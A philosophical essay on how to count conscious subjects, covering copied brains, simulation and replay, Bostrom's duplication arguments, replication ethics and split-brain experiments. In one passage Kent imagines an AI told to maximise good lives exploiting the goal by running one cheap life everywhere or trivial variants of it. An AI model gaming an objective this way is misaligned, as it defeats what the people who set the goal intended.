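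Finally, an attendant named Spoilar realises that if one neuron can stand in for another, and if position and order make no difference, one neuron of each type firing once would provide every possible experience. Neurons of every type are already firing in the attendants' heads, so the project is unnecessary. But Spoilar's own experiences might also depend on no more than these firings. He would then have no reason to trust his beliefs about brains, including the ones that led him to this conclusion. Zuboff argues that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

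So the reader has to reject some step, and some readers will reject one that comes before the accident. Grush reports that Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson argue that a brain without its normal exchanges with a body would not work normally. Grush thinks distance itself is harmless. He considers a brain that controls its body by radio, and compares the transmitters to a telephone, which lets two people talk without being in the same room. If the link is fast and reliable enough, every neuron still affects the others as it did before. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to object to the wires, unless they think experience depends on something spatial, such as the brain's electromagnetic field.

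Functionalists should object when the cartridges replace the wires. Wires would pass on whatever the left half did, but a cartridge plays its program regardless, so if a scientist disturbed a neuron on the left, the right half would not respond. Supporters of integrated information theory should object for the same reason, because their theory depends on physical cause and effect. Deciding where to object is hardest for people who think that only the firing counts, because the cartridges preserve every firing. They might object to running the halves on different days, because the parts of an experience have to occur together, but the scientists would give their usual reply that this makes no difference to the neurons.

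That reply is weaker than it sounds. It shows that the young man couldn't notice the change, but he couldn't have noticed it even if it had ended his experiences. The scientists also say that a mouth connected to the brain would report that he was enjoying himself. It would report this whether or not it was true, because the cartridges help produce the firings that move the mouth.

Dennett and Hofstadter, in their reflections printed after the story, complain that the cartridges hide most of the work. They imagine a strike that shuts down all television stations, after which IBM mails out devices that feed ten channels of programmes into people's sets. Somebody would have to make those programmes, just as somebody has to work out a lifetime of impulses for the young man's brain. They admit that this objection has limited force, since what is impossible in practice may still be possible in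 principle. Their better objection is to Spoilar's last step. By the same reasoning, publishers could print the alphabet once and never print another book. Letters make a book only in a certain order, and it is reasonable to think that neurons, too, produce experiences only when ordered in a certain way.

### Record, run and replay

There is an easy way to fill the cartridges, which is to record the impulses while the brain is whole and play them back later. Tom could do the same with his book. Suppose he keeps a log of which neurons he marked on each pass while working out the answer about the violin. The following year, his assistant reads through the log and switches on a small lamp for each neuron in turn. We can now distinguish three things:

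- The book on its shelf is a *record*. It specifies how Einstein's brain would respond, but nothing is happening in it.
- Tom's work is a *run*. He works out each set of marks from the one before, and he would have got different marks if he had started with a different question.
- The assistant's lamps are a *replay*. They light up in the same order as the marks, but no lamp has any effect on the next, and a new question would make no difference to them.

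Someone who plays through a famous chess game from a newspaper makes every move that the grandmasters made. If we moved one of the pieces, she could no longer follow the printed moves, whereas the grandmasters would have found new ones. Functionalists can therefore deny that a replay of Einstein's brain has experiences while accepting that a run does. But the difference lies in what would have happened if something had changed, and it is not obvious how that could affect what someone feels now.

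### Maudlin's Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin built an argument on this difficulty in his 1989 paper *Computation and Consciousness*. Suppose a machine named Klara has an experience when it runs a certain program on a certain input. Klara stores data in troughs of water, which it fills and empties as the program directs. Maudlin designs a second machine, Olympia, for that input alone. Its builder knows in advance what Klara will do, so he lines up the troughs in the order Klara would visit them. An arm moves along the line and makes the same changes, but it would make them even if something different had happened at the previous trough.

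Functionalists will say that Olympia is only a replay, because it could not respond correctly to a different input. So Maudlin adds spare copies of Klara, each stopped at the right stage of the program. If a trough is not in the expected condition, a copy takes over and finishes the computation. Olympia now responds correctly to every input. But when it receives the original input, the copies never move, and everything happens exactly as it would have without them.

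Three claims now conflict:

1. Running the right program is enough for an experience.
2. A machine runs a program only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs.
3. Whether a machine has an experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity in it at that time.

By the first two claims, Olympia has the experience with the spare copies attached and may well lack it without them. By the third, the copies cannot matter. If somebody jammed the copies with a broom handle, a functionalist would have to say that the experience might vanish even though nothing that was happening had changed. One could avoid the conflict by saying that Olympia has the experience even without the copies, but Maudlin's arm does so little that this is hard to believe. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* sums up this type of objection by describing computation as "counterfactually loaded unlike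 consciousness". Facts about what would have happened help determine which computation a machine performs, but they don't seem to help determine whether somebody is in pain. Bostrom's later example of computers whose parts work only by luck raises a related problem.

Many functionalists would reject the third claim, since many facts about the present depend on what would happen in other circumstances. A guard who sits by a quiet door all night is guarding it because he would stop an intruder, whereas a cardboard guard in the same chair is not guarding it. But guarding is partly a matter of being ready, and a headache seems to depend only on what is actually happening. Anyone who gives this reply has to accept that experiences, like guarding, depend partly on what would happen in other circumstances, even though they don't seem to.

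Another functionalist reply is that Olympia does not run the program in the right way even with the copies attached, because Klara's earlier states bring about its later ones, while Olympia's arm produces each state separately. If so, Olympia has no experience with or without the copies, and jamming them makes no difference. I think this is the better reply for a functionalist, but it makes experience depend on more than the right responses to every input, so functionalists have to say which inner workings count.

 

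### Simulating and having

People who compare a simulated brain to a simulated storm can use Tom's book as their clearest case. On their view, Tom works out what Einstein would have felt without anybody feeling it, even if he gets every reply right. Supporters of integrated information theory say something similar about ordinary computers.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma reply that "simulation" covers several different relations. In an external simulation, an observer treats the states of one thing as standing for the states of another, as meteorologists do with the numbers in a weather model. A system implements a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, for other possible inputs as well as the actual one. It intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also real distinctions within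 the system that affect what it does, and not groupings that an observer has chosen. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this intrinsic organisation, anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say which part of the organisation it lacks.

The assistant's lamps fail this test because they match only one run. Tom and the book together do better. The pencil marks affect what happens next only because Tom reads them, but if he is part of the system, the marks have a real effect within it.

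It is harder to say how much of the inside has to match. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma defined a system's states by their effects on its output. Let *b<sub>x</sub>*(*w*) be the output a system would give after a series of inputs *w* if it started in state *x*. Then *x* and *y* are the same functional state if *b<sub>x</sub>*(*w*) = *b<sub>y</sub>*(*w*) for every possible *w*. Two systems that give the same outputs for all inputs therefore have the same structure. Einstein's book would have the same structure as a gigantic table that listed his reply to every possible conversation, and Olympia with its spare copies would have the same structure as Klara.

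Kanai and Ma now think this leaves out too much. They propose that we also compare what happens inside two systems when we interfere with their parts. This distinguishes the book from the table, since changing one neuron's page can alter the pages Tom marks next, and the table has no neurons to change. Olympia is less clear, because if we empty a trough that should be full, a spare copy detects this and carries on as Klara would. Whether the two machines match depends on whether we include the arm and the idle copies in the comparison, and Kanai and Ma leave that choice to theories of consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue need not be persuaded by any of this.

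### A backup on the shelf

Suppose the technicians who scanned Ruth saved the scan to a disk without building anything. The disk is like Einstein's book before Tom opens it. Functionalists should say there is still only one subject, because nothing is running. Biological theorists agree, because the disk is not alive, and so do supporters of integrated information theory, because a stored file does not have a brain's causal structure. Even if the disk preserves Ruth as a type, it doesn't feel or notice anything.

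Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, part of which appears in the same anthology as the stories by Hofstadter and Zuboff, treats such files as ordinary. In a line quoted on the website book excerptise, a character named Austin Worms has a new tape made every six months, "just to be safe". If the tapes are only records, storing ten of them creates no new subjects, and wiping nine ends nobody's experiences. Wiping tapes may still be a serious loss, since they might be the only way to bring someone like Worms back.

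If the technicians run Ruth's scan on a computer, functionalists will say that this creates a second subject with Ruth's memories of breakfast. If they only play back a recording of how her brain behaved at breakfast, most functionalists will say that nobody tastes the toast again. People who think that experience depends only on what actually happens have less reason to distinguish the two cases. For them, if the playback reproduces the activity closely enough, someone does taste the toast again, even though that subject could not answer questions.

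## Two brains in exactly the same state

Suppose the technicians run Ruth's scan on two computers at the same time. Each computer also simulates a room with a red wall, and its Ruth wakes up there. The computers are identical and nothing random happens in either, so the two simulations stay in step. When one Ruth wonders what there is for lunch, so does the other, at the same moment. If functionalists are right, either computer running alone would produce an experience. The question is how many experiences there are when both run.

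Bostrom considers two living brains that match down to the last atom. According to Duplication, there are two separate streams of experience that are exactly alike. According to Unification, there is only one stream, which either brain could have supported alone.

The two views differ only while the match is exact. If one of the walls turns blue, there are two experiences on either view. In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines that a machine has scanned and copied a man named Bob. Kent thinks it natural to count two people afterwards, even if their experiences differ only in that one has seen a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments. He finds it "extremely strained" to speak of one person with two bodies.

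The two sides agree about all the physical facts. Bostrom argues that they still disagree about more than the meaning of a word, because the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn about the world.

### Bostrom's case for Duplication

Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy would add a second pain, there is a strong moral reason not to make it. But if Unification is true, copying the brain adds no pain, because both brains will support the pain that already exists. By the same reasoning, it would be harmless to put a healthy brain into agony if another brain somewhere was already in exactly that state. Bostrom finds it implausible that torture is any less wrong because the victim's brain has a match elsewhere.

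He adds that such matches may exist. Writing in 2006, he took the astronomical evidence to suggest that the universe is infinite, and random processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any possible state. In an infinite universe, every such state would therefore occur somewhere, whatever we did. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication, because one more pain does not increase an infinite total. But on Duplication the torturer has still caused a pain that would not otherwise have existed, and we can blame him for it.

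Bostrom's argument from evidence concerns the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe. Its temperature is about 2.7 K, or 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a million observers measure it and ten of them wrongly get 3.1 K. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that everyone who gets the same reading has exactly the same experience. We can then compare this with a universe in which the true temperature is 3.1 K and ten observers wrongly get 2.7 K:

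| Number of experiences | True temperature 2.7 K | True temperature 3.1 K |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication: reading 2.7 K | 999,990 | 10 |
| Duplication: reading 3.1 K | 10 | 999,990 |
| Unification: reading 2.7 K | 1 | 1 |
| Unification: reading 3.1 K | 1 | 1 |

If Duplication is true, the experience of reading 2.7 K is 99,999 times as common when that is the true temperature, so having it is excellent evidence that the temperature is 2.7 K. If Unification is true, there is one experience of each kind whatever the true temperature is, so having that experience is no evidence about the temperature.

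Real observers differ in countless ways, but a large enough universe would contain every possible version of both experiences. There might be more possible experiences of reading 2.7 K than of reading 3.1 K, say three thousand against one thousand. But as Bostrom points out, the ratio would be three to one whatever the true temperature was, so it wouldn't be evidence for either temperature.

The argument assumes that you should reason roughly as if your own observation were drawn at random from all observations. A supporter of Unification could reply that an experience produced by 999,990 brains deserves more weight than one produced by ten. Bostrom accepts that there may be other ways to avoid the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks they would be less natural than Duplication. This weighting would also leave little of the original disagreement. Bostrom suggests that part of what Duplication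 means is its consequences for ethics and evidence. Someone who weighted every pain and observation by the number of brains involved would accept all those consequences and disagree only about whether to call the experiences "two".

His remaining argument is that your experience should not depend on a distant duplicate of your brain. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it began a sequence of states that had already occurred in some faraway galaxy. This seems very odd, because nothing in that galaxy can affect us.

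A supporter of Unification can instead say that your brain still supports an experience at 10:34 but no longer adds to the total number of experiences. Similarly, printing a copy of *Ulysses* adds to the number of novels in the world only if the novel doesn't already exist, even in another country, and nobody finds that odd. The argument will therefore appeal mainly to people who already think that an experience is more like a reading of a novel than like the novel itself.

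### Swapping two brains a quarter at a time

Zuboff, who wrote the story of the scattered brain, was the only philosopher Bostrom could find who had explicitly taken a side, and he disagreed with Bostrom. In *One Self*, Zuboff traces his view to the autumn of 1961, when a school friend mentioned that Soviet scientists had tried to swap the brains of dogs. He began to imagine his own experiment.

A mad scientist has taken your brain and put it at one end of an operating table. At the other end is an exact duplicate. He stimulates both just as your senses would have stimulated your brain if he had left it alone, so you notice nothing. Then he starts to exchange parts:

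1. He swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the activity of neither brain changes. It would be strange to say that you had moved to the other end of the table along with a quarter of your brain, or that a quarter of you had. You seem to be where you were.
2. He swaps a second quarter. If the first swap made no difference to where you are, this one shouldn't either.
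3. He swaps the third quarter and then the fourth, with the same result.

You should still be at your original end of the table, although all the matter that was there is now at the other end. But if the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and exchanged them, we would have said that you had moved. The two procedures leave the same matter in the same places and differ only in their history. Zuboff finds it very implausible that this difference could decide where you are. He concludes that you were never at just one end, and that one subject had one experience in both places from the start.

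Zuboff compares an experience to a novel, which stays the same however many copies there are. In talks, he has cut two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* down the spine and swapped their first halves, which changes the copies but not the novel. He suggests that the sense of being here, now, is part of the pattern, as the setting is part of a novel, and exists equally in every brain that has the pattern. An experience can therefore be like a novel even though it seems to happen at a particular time and place. On this view, if a meteorite killed you mid-sentence and a brain somewhere in the universe had the experience of finishing the sentence, you would finish it, even billions of years earlier or later.

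Bostrom replies that the exchange does not affect how many experiences there are. At every stage there is a working brain at each end of the table, and an experience that depends on it. There are two streams of experience whether we say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put and exchanged all their matter. Similarly, if two five-a-side football teams swapped one player at each stoppage until everyone had changed sides, spectators could argue about whether the teams had changed ends, but there would have been two teams on the pitch throughout.

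This answers Zuboff on the question of counting, but it leaves open where *you* are when the scientist has finished. That is a question about survival, which Bostrom sets aside. Someone who thinks this question must have an answer, and that neither the gradual exchange nor its history can settle it, will still be drawn to Zuboff's conclusion.

Hauskeller gives another answer with his example of two absorbed readers, who he thinks remain two people however alike their thoughts become. Zuboff would reject the example because he denies that they were ever two subjects. Hauskeller also doubts that a copied brain would have similar experiences, a position he also defends in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading* (2012). If he is right, the two brains might never have been in the same conscious state. But this doubt has more force against a computer model of Ruth than against Zuboff's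 duplicate, a living brain that matches yours in every detail anyone could detect.

### One self in all experience

So far, Zuboff has argued only that exactly similar experiences are one experience. He then has the scientist give the two brains different experiences, a jab in the back in one and a familiar voice in the other. The single subject was in both brains a moment earlier, and nothing about either brain marks it as the one where that subject continues. Zuboff concludes that you feel the jab and also hear the voice, but not together. He says the same of patients after surgeons have disconnected the two halves of their brains.

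He argues that both experiences are yours because each has a quality he calls immediacy, which means that it is present to whoever is having it. Since all experience has this quality, he concludes that there is only one self, which is you, your neighbour and every other conscious creature, and that self-interest should extend to all of them. This doesn't mean that people can read one another's minds. You cannot feel your neighbour's toothache because no nerves connect you, but he thinks it is still yours, just as the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago was yours even though you probably cannot recall it.

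If we count subjects by unified streams of experience, the jab and the voice belong to two subjects. Zuboff would agree that the streams are separate, but he doesn't count subjects this way, and he claims that both streams have the same owner. So someone can accept Unification without accepting a single universal self, and the argument from one to the other depends mostly on the idea of immediacy. The fact that all experiences share a quality doesn't obviously show that they share an owner, just as the fact that all coins are round doesn't show that they belong to the same person.

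Zuboff also argues from probability. Suppose you find a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. One witness says they are ordinary coins and another says they are double-headed. The second witness is more believable, because ordinary coins would land like that only once in 2<sup>1000</sup> throws. On the usual view of persons, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of about 200 million reached the egg first, and the same had to happen for each of your ancestors. On Zuboff's view, any child would have been you, so your existence did not depend on luck.

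One reply is that your parents were always quite likely to have some child, and whoever was born could have marvelled at her luck in the same way. Zuboff anticipates this and says your birth is special for you even if it is special for nobody else. But this assumes that, besides the fact that a certain woman was born, there is a further fact that she is *you*. Zuboff himself thinks such further facts are an illusion, so his argument works only against people who believe in them. Anyone else can still hold that there are many subjects without having to explain an incredible coincidence.

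### Splitting a wire

If Duplication is true, there must be some point in the process of copying a brain at which the second experience begins. Bostrom looks for it by assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and then turning one such computer into two. He starts with a single copper wire:

1. Electrical signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat surface that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
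3. Someone puts a thin sheet of insulating material where we imagined the surface.
4. Someone cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves of the wire far apart, adjusting the power supply so that the two resulting computers have the same current and voltage as the original.

After similar changes to every wire, memory register and logic gate, there are two computers running the same program. According to Duplication, there is one stream of experience at step 1 and there are two after step 4. The second stream cannot begin at step 2, because imagining a surface does nothing to a wire. It cannot begin at step 4 either, because the halves already work independently by then and are only moved apart. Bostrom concludes that it begins at step 3.

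The insulator changes what would happen if something went differently. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half, so the halves could not carry out different computations. Once the insulator is in place, each half would respond separately to its own inputs. Bostrom notes that another account of computation, by the philosopher Colin Klein, gives the same result. Klein's account is based on the dispositions of a machine's parts, and the two halves have separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal only after step 3.

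This raises the same difficulty as Maudlin's Olympia. No current crosses the middle of the wire before or after step 3, so the signals are the same, yet the number of experiences has doubled. People who think that experience depends only on what actually happens cannot accept this result. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* asks whether the insulator is needed at all, since the upper and lower halves of the parts already go through the right states without it. If it isn't, the undivided computer already had two experiences, and we could count still more by dividing each wire into thirds or quarters.

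In *Replication Ethics* (2019), Kent uses the same thought to support the other side. He points out that we could describe an ordinary computer as several computers running in parallel by subdividing its wires. If there is no sharp difference between running a program once and running it several times, he suggests, then even copies that are far apart might share a single set of experiences. Bostrom can answer that the difference lies in whether the halves could behave differently from each other. But only people who think that what would have happened matters can give this answer.

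### A computer with a slicing switch

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, use the divided wire to object to those theories. They describe a computer that runs on water. Someone can slice every gate and connection in half, which leaves two identical computers carrying out the same computation. A switch can make and undo the slices any number of times without changing the amount of matter in the system.

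Suppose this computer is running Ruth while she has a headache. On Duplication, a technician creates a second headache by flicking the switch and removes one by flicking it back, though no Ruth notices anything. If she is enjoying her breakfast instead, flicking the switch creates a second experience of enjoyment. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy raise this problem for theories on which consciousness doesn't depend on the material. They include integrated information theory because it also ties consciousness to a certain causal structure, which each half of the computer would seem to have.

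A functionalist could accept the result. While the slices are in place there are two computers, since either could go on to do something the other didn't. It is surprising that such a small change should create a mind, but perhaps only because nothing so easily divisible has ever been conscious before. She could instead adopt Unification, so that the switch doesn't change the number of experiences, but then she would have to answer Bostrom's arguments about pain and evidence. Or she could give up the idea that only organisation matters, and tie the quantity of experience to something that slicing doesn't change, such as the amount of matter.

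Similar puzzles arise about time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* describes a case from Derek Shiller in which one machine interleaves two computations, doing a little of each in turn. He asks whether the experiences would merge or stay distinct. When the computations are identical, as with the two Ruths, the machine does every step twice. It isn't obvious whether a supporter of Duplication should count this as two experiences or as one that takes twice as long.

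### Computers that work by luck

Bostrom also considers cases in which the number of streams of experience seems to be neither one nor two. In the simpler kind, someone duplicates only part of a computer, using parallel circuits that split and later rejoin. Doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, because one gate is too simple to have any. But if the doubled part is large enough, and separate for long enough, to produce some experience by itself, that fragment of experience exists twice. For example, there might be one whole stream of Ruth's experience and a second copy of only the part in which she sees the red wall.

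The more puzzling cases involve unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Bostrom imagines one that gives the right output with a probability of 0.99 each time. A program that used such gates a thousand times would run without error only about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose one of those runs occurs, so that every gate happens to do what a reliable gate would have done.

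We can imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, and suppose that on one run of each, every gate gives the right output. At one end, the gates are perfect, and the computer runs the program and has the whole experience. At the other, the gates' outputs don't depend on their inputs and are right only by chance, like coin tosses that land in the right order. Bostrom does not think this computer runs the program at all, so on his view it has no experience.

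The computers in between cannot have just a fragment of the experience, because there is no more reason to count one part of the program as running than any other. It also seems arbitrary to say that the experience vanishes when the reliability drops by some tiny amount. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience declines gradually. One computer in the middle might support 0.85 of a mind, and a computer whose halves are only partly separated might support 1.78.

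A fractional experience in this sense feels no different from a whole one, so a pain whose quantity falls from 1 to 0.3 feels exactly as bad as before. Bostrom says there is less of it in the same sense as there is less pain when one person has a certain headache than when two people do. He therefore thinks, contrary to an argument by Chalmers, that experience could also fade unnoticed in a brain that surgeons were replacing piece by piece.

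The number 0.85 is only an example, and Bostrom gives no formula for calculating the quantity of experience from the reliability of the gates. He also considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. He answers that we could still adopt fractions as a more exact way to describe such cases.

The argument depends on the assumption that reliability matters even when nothing goes wrong. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on actual events will say that every lucky run has the full experience, since the gates do the same things in each, and will then have to say the same of the coin tosses.

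### Between one subject and two

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that fractions of a subject could arise on almost any scientific theory of consciousness, and not only from strange computers. They too count one subject for each unified stream of experience.

They argue that whatever produces consciousness comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many of its systems to use. But "widely enough" has no obvious boundary. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 produced exactly one subject. If the sizes in between were intermediate cases, we could give them values between 0 and 1, but we wouldn't know whether a size of 1,500 should count as a half.

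Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an intermediate number of subjects from an indeterminate number. In the first case there might be exactly 7/8 of a subject, and in the second there might be no fact about whether there is a subject. They argue only that at least one of these can happen, and they report that other philosophers find indeterminacy easier to accept than fractions.

For cases between one and two subjects, Schwitzgebel and Nelson borrow an example from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which surgeons join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. Anyone who insists that the number of subjects is always whole has to say that one tiny connection turned two subjects into one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this bold claim needs a strong argument, because the change in the brains is so small.

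Their own example is an AI system in orbit linked to 200 robots on the planet below, each with its own processor. If the links are rich enough, there is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If they are sparse, there may be 201 subjects. Halfway between, saying there are 101 subjects would be misleading, because it suggests 101 separate minds like ours. They compare such a system to a cloudy sky, where we can sometimes count the clouds but sometimes it is better to draw a map.

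Two subjects might also overlap. If two aliens' brains shared a little tissue, each alien might have a million experiences of its own and share only one with the other, the faint sound of a distant motor. They would seem to be two subjects. If they instead shared a million experiences and differed only in that one saw a green dot and the other a red dot, they would seem to be a single subject whose experience was very slightly disunified. If their brains gradually fused, they would pass from the first arrangement to the second, and somewhere in the middle there would be no clear answer to whether they were one subject or two.

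Many people will object that they cannot imagine being 7/8 of a subject, or having two experiences that are only partly together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because imagining it in the ordinary way would mean imagining the one definite thing it is like to be something for which there isn't one definite thing it is like. Our failure to imagine such subjects is therefore poor evidence against them, but that doesn't show they are possible. The case for them rests on the gradual processes underneath. Integrated information theory is an exception, since its mathematics always yields a whole number of subjects, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson find the resulting sharp boundaries implausible.

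These examples all depend on links between the minds, and the two Ruths have none. On Duplication, they are clearly two subjects. On Unification, Roelofs's series could begin and end with one subject if the brains matched exactly and the surgeons joined them symmetrically.

### What a second copy is worth

Kent asks whether anyone should want more copies of an identical experience. In the thought experiment, Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Technicians can scan it and let her live out a good life in a simulated world. The computer is sealed off, so her simulated life won't affect anyone outside. The technicians can simulate only *N* lives, either by running exactly the same life for Alice *N* times or by running one life each for Alice, Bob and the other patients in her position.

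If a life is worth *V* and we add up the values, both plans are worth *N* × *V*. Running Alice's life repeatedly would probably be cheaper, because it takes only one scan, so we ought to prefer it. Kent thinks something is wrong with this and distinguishes two objections. Replication futility is the view that the extra runs add nothing. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that they add less than different lives would. He sees no good reason for it to matter whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

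Unification would explain why the extra runs are futile, because there would be only one set of experiences to value. But Kent points out that one can accept Duplication and still believe in futility. Each run of Alice's life might be a separate series of experiences, yet once the universe contains that life, repeating it might do no further good, even for Alice. This weakens the link Bostrom makes between the number of experiences and ethics, because two people can agree that there are a thousand experiences and disagree about whether the last 999 matter.

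It is harder to explain why the extra runs should be worth something but less than the first. We value the eleventh orange less than the first because we get tired of oranges. Nobody gets tired of Alice, because nobody meets her and she doesn't remember her other lives. Kent still feels that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting and less good than one with a billion different people. He also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have one each.

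Kent's example involves good lives, whereas Bostrom's copied brain is in agony, and this may be why they lead in opposite directions. Suppose the technicians had mistakenly started a thousand identical runs of a life of constant pain, and could stop 999 of them. Most people would think it mattered whether they did. Anyone who agrees, but sees no point in repeating a happy life, has to explain why repetition makes suffering worse without making happiness better. Perhaps variety is a separate good, which a billion happy Alices would lack, but its absence would do nothing to relieve a thousand identical sufferers.

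Two papers from 2026 discuss how to count identical running programs. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, if two physically distinct systems have the organisation that consciousness requires, there are two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai define a self by its memories, beliefs and goals and by how these guide its behaviour. On their account, two identical copies realise the same self and have the same interests, though each copy is a separate candidate for moral concern. If welfare consists in achieving one's goals, a thousand copies do not have a thousand times as much at stake. But Yoshizawa and Kanai allow that if welfare depends on experience, we may have to count each copy separately.

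Copies that are almost identical are a problem for Unification. Kent supposes that one emulation of Alice sees a slightly different shade of red throughout her life, with no other effect on her. Such a small difference should hardly change the value of running her. But on Unification, an exact second copy of a suffering Alice adds no pain, whereas a copy that saw red slightly differently would have a separate stream of experience whenever red was in view, and its pain at those times would count in full. A supporter of Unification could avoid this jump by treating very similar experiences as one too, but would then have to say how similar they must be. Zuboff's answer is that no difference is ever great enough to separate two subjects.

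Kent runs into the same problem when he imagines telling an AI to create as many good human lives as possible. It might find the life that takes the fewest resources to emulate and run it everywhere. If we told it that identical lives don't count, it might make trivial variations on a single life. We would need to give it a measure of how similar two lives are, and Kent doesn't know of a satisfactory one. He is also wary of applying any such measure to people alive now, because it could become a disguised way of dehumanising a group someone dislikes. He suggests that, by any sensible measure, living people would be far too different from one another for the question to arise.

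## One brain whose halves are disconnected

Nobody has copied a human brain, but surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres in some people with severe epilepsy. This connection, the corpus callosum, is a band of about 250 million nerve fibres. Seizures can spread through it from one hemisphere to the other, and cutting it can contain them. Some surgeons have also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, but they leave deeper structures such as the brainstem intact, and both hemispheres stay connected to the senses and the muscles.

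If cutting the corpus callosum turns one stream of experience into two, it is the closest real case to one subject becoming two. The early patients gave little sign of this, since they behaved normally in company and said they felt unchanged. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for if people could manage so well without it. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he began with cats and monkeys. His team also cut the crossing between the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. They could then train one hemisphere at a time, and even teach the second the reverse of what the first had learned.

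### What patients said and what their hands did

In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing people. When we look straight ahead, signals from the left of centre go first to the right hemisphere, and signals from the right go to the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand, while the left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. So the experimenter asks a patient to stare at a dot and flashes a word or picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move.

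In one test the words "key ring" appear for a tenth of a second, with "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says she saw "ring". If the experimenter then asks her to find the object with her left hand among items hidden behind a screen, she picks out a key and rejects a ring.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why. In another experiment, a number appeared on Joe's left and he tried to guess it aloud. His left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like a game between two players, though de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the answer and only had trouble saying it.

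A patient known as JW saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) report in *Unifying control over the body* that he never drew a hot dog. Both words influenced what his hand drew, but they were not combined into a single meaning.

The experiments show that a word could guide the patient's left hand when she could not report it in speech. Saying that the right hemisphere knew about the key and the left hemisphere didn't goes beyond this result, because it treats each hemisphere as somebody who can know things.

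### Answering with either hand

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the standard description. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. According to The Psychologist, all five experiments were variations on one task, in which something appeared on the left or right and the patient reported it by pointing or speaking.

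On the textbook account, a patient should be able to respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues confirmed that the patients could not compare objects on opposite sides. But both patients were fully aware when something appeared anywhere in view, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice.

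Pinto and colleagues asked the patients how confident they were, to check whether they were only making lucky guesses while unconscious information crossed between the hemispheres. The result was the same on the trials where the patients felt sure, so Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception without creating two perceivers.

Volz and colleagues offer three other explanations. Some information about where things are may cross through the deeper structures that surgeons leave intact. For simple pointing, each hemisphere may be able to control the hand on its own side. The hemispheres may also exchange signals through eye or face movements too small for an observer to see, which is called cross-cueing. An earlier patient, LB, could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently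 until one of them "stood out".

Pinto's team replied that their patients' hands responded about equally fast whichever side the object was on, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had many years to practise, and that Pinto's team had not reported how long the spoken answers took. According to Discover, Pinto's team also accepted that the patients' brains might have reconnected in new ways in the decades since their operations.

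A later study of DDC, *Visual integration across fixation*, makes the confidence ratings harder to interpret. DDC was very poor at matching things on opposite sides but was very confident that he was doing well. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to work step by step.

Cross-cueing would explain how two subjects could behave like one, but it isn't evidence that there are two. For that, Volz and colleagues cite other experiments, including one in which split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when half of it was on each side, as if two people were sharing the work. Healthy people were no faster with the divided display. However, separate processing doesn't have to mean separate experience. De Haan and colleagues describe evidence that when healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks those on one side, yet the person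 seems to see them all.

The 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues has authors from both sides of the dispute, including Pinto and Volz, and they agree that the evidence cannot yet settle it. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining something, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers picking at random would agree about a quarter of the time. A consistent mismatch would count against a single mind. There may be little time to try this, because hospitals now seldom perform the full operation and, as Pinto says in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the number of patients is falling fast.

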